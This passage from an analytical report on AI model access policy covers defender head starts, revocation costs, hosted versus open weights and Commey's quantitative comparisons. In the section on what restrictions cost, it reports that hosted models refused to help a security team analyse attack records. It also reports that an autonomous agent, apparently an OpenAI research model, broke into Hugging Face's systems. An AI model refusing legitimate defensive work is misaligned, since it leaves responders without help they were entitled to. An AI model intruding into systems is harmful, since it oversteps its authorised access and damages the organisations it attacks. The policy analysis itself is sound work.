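A developer can also give defenders access to a model before anyone else. This doesn't reduce what transfers, but it lets defenders use the model's findings first, so attackers who get the same findings later can do less with them. When AWS began offering Mythos Preview in April, AWS and Anthropic gave priority to companies and open-source maintainers whose software serves hundreds of millions of people, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

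A head start works only if defenders install their repairs before attackers get a similar model. Commey gives the probability of this as

*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a head start of three months succeeds about 42% of the time and one of a year about 70%. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers fast (4), a year gives only an 11% chance, and even an unlimited head start would never do better than one in nine.

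A developer should judge a head start by how many repairs defenders have installed. It may also need to help small open-source projects that have nobody to install repairs. Commey's formula assumes that no chosen defender will leak the model, which looks optimistic after the Mythos Preview incident.

### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can hinder the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Commey reports that the company's security team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of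 the break-in.

Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that security teams keep their own tested model for work that hosted models refuse. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with detailed logs and a later review.

Restrictions also limit research. People who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, audit it independently, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and run it without sending private data to anyone. Toh and Jain acknowledge these benefits and would keep weights open for less capable systems, but would restrict the most capable ones to vetted organisations.

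This makes access unequal. A large bank can join an approved list more easily than a volunteer who maintains a software library, even if thousands of companies use the library. Toh and Jain want public bodies to set the levels of access, so that developers don't decide alone who gets which model. They would assign each system to a level based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record.

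Those bodies should also consider how much users would keep after losing access. They could reasonably allow wider access to a model whose help users need every day than to an equally dangerous one whose help they need only once, because revoking access to the first would achieve more.

### Customers who depend on the model

Developers will be less willing to withdraw a model as more customers rely on it. Microsoft pulled Tay and Meta pulled Galactica within days, before many people had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other businesses depend on their models. A sudden shutdown could break those businesses' software and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It would also send customers to competitors, including less careful ones. Issuers of web certificates have delayed revocations for similar reasons.

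Governments don't want to lose access either. According to Commey, a US national-security memorandum from June 2026 told agencies to prevent suppliers from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing mission systems. In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for other users. An army has good reason to want software that a supplier can't switch off during an operation, but this leaves the developer with less power to stop the army from using a model that turns out to be unsafe.

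A plan should include the delay caused by this reluctance in the time to cut-off. In the worked example, each day of hesitation before the substitute arrives adds a loss of 65 units, so a week of arguing with an important customer adds a loss of 455.

Developers can reduce the problem by arranging a fallback for each critical customer and practising the switch. An older model can probably take over a hospital's appointment scheduling, for example, and may be much worse at hacking. But if the fallback can do the dangerous task almost as well, the developer has supplied a substitute for the revoked model on the first day. Developers could also keep critical customers connected to the original model, though criminals might then try to use their accounts.

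O'Brien and colleagues think developers may need outside support, such as regulation, industry standards or financial incentives, to shut a model down when they should. Expiring access could also help, because a customer that has to renew every few months has more reason to keep a fallback ready in case renewal fails.

### Does restriction mostly delay legitimate users?

One argument against restricting models is that the most dangerous people have other ways to get them. An intelligence service may be able to steal the weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use another country's model. A volunteer who maintains a software library often can't do any of these things. Restriction may therefore delay the volunteer longer than the intelligence service.

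Commey's model tests this argument. In its basic case, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both of them the model, raising the defender's chance of access by 50 percentage points and the adversary's by 39.

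Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions: permanent hosted access, a head start for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Immediate publication with safeguards ranked best in 43.6% of cases, a head start in 31.3%, permanent hosted access in 18.3%, and immediate publication with few restrictions in 6.8%.

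Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Hosted access came out ahead in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Still, the model is a good reason to ask who a restriction delays before crediting it with a safety benefit. Commey also warns that a developer earns subscription income from hosted access whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the developer's preference for restriction is weak evidence that restriction improves safety.

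The best argument for hosted access is that publishing the weights would give nearly the whole capability at once to people with few skills and little money, whom Commey calls opportunistic adversaries. They can't steal weights or distill a model themselves. When Commey assumed that misuse by this group was in the lowest quarter of its range, hosted access was the better option in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 38.2% in the highest quarter. Publication also can't be reversed, while a developer that starts with hosted access can still publish later. The developer can also shorten the delay for defenders by admitting more of them, without giving the model to everyone.

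Commey's model treats access as all or nothing and doesn't include the capability people keep after losing it. This residual capability somewhat weakens the case for hosted access, since a developer that later shuts out a user recovers only part of what it gave them. That weakness doesn't apply to people the developer never admitted, who have nothing from the model to keep.

In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the effect of revocation can differ widely between groups. If amateurs retain 35 units a day and find no substitute all year, revocation removes 65% of what full access would have given them. An intelligence service that already has a substitute worth 90 units loses only 10%. A volunteer defender who retains 35 units and can't find another model also loses 65%, and a plan has to subtract that loss from the benefit of stopping the amateurs.
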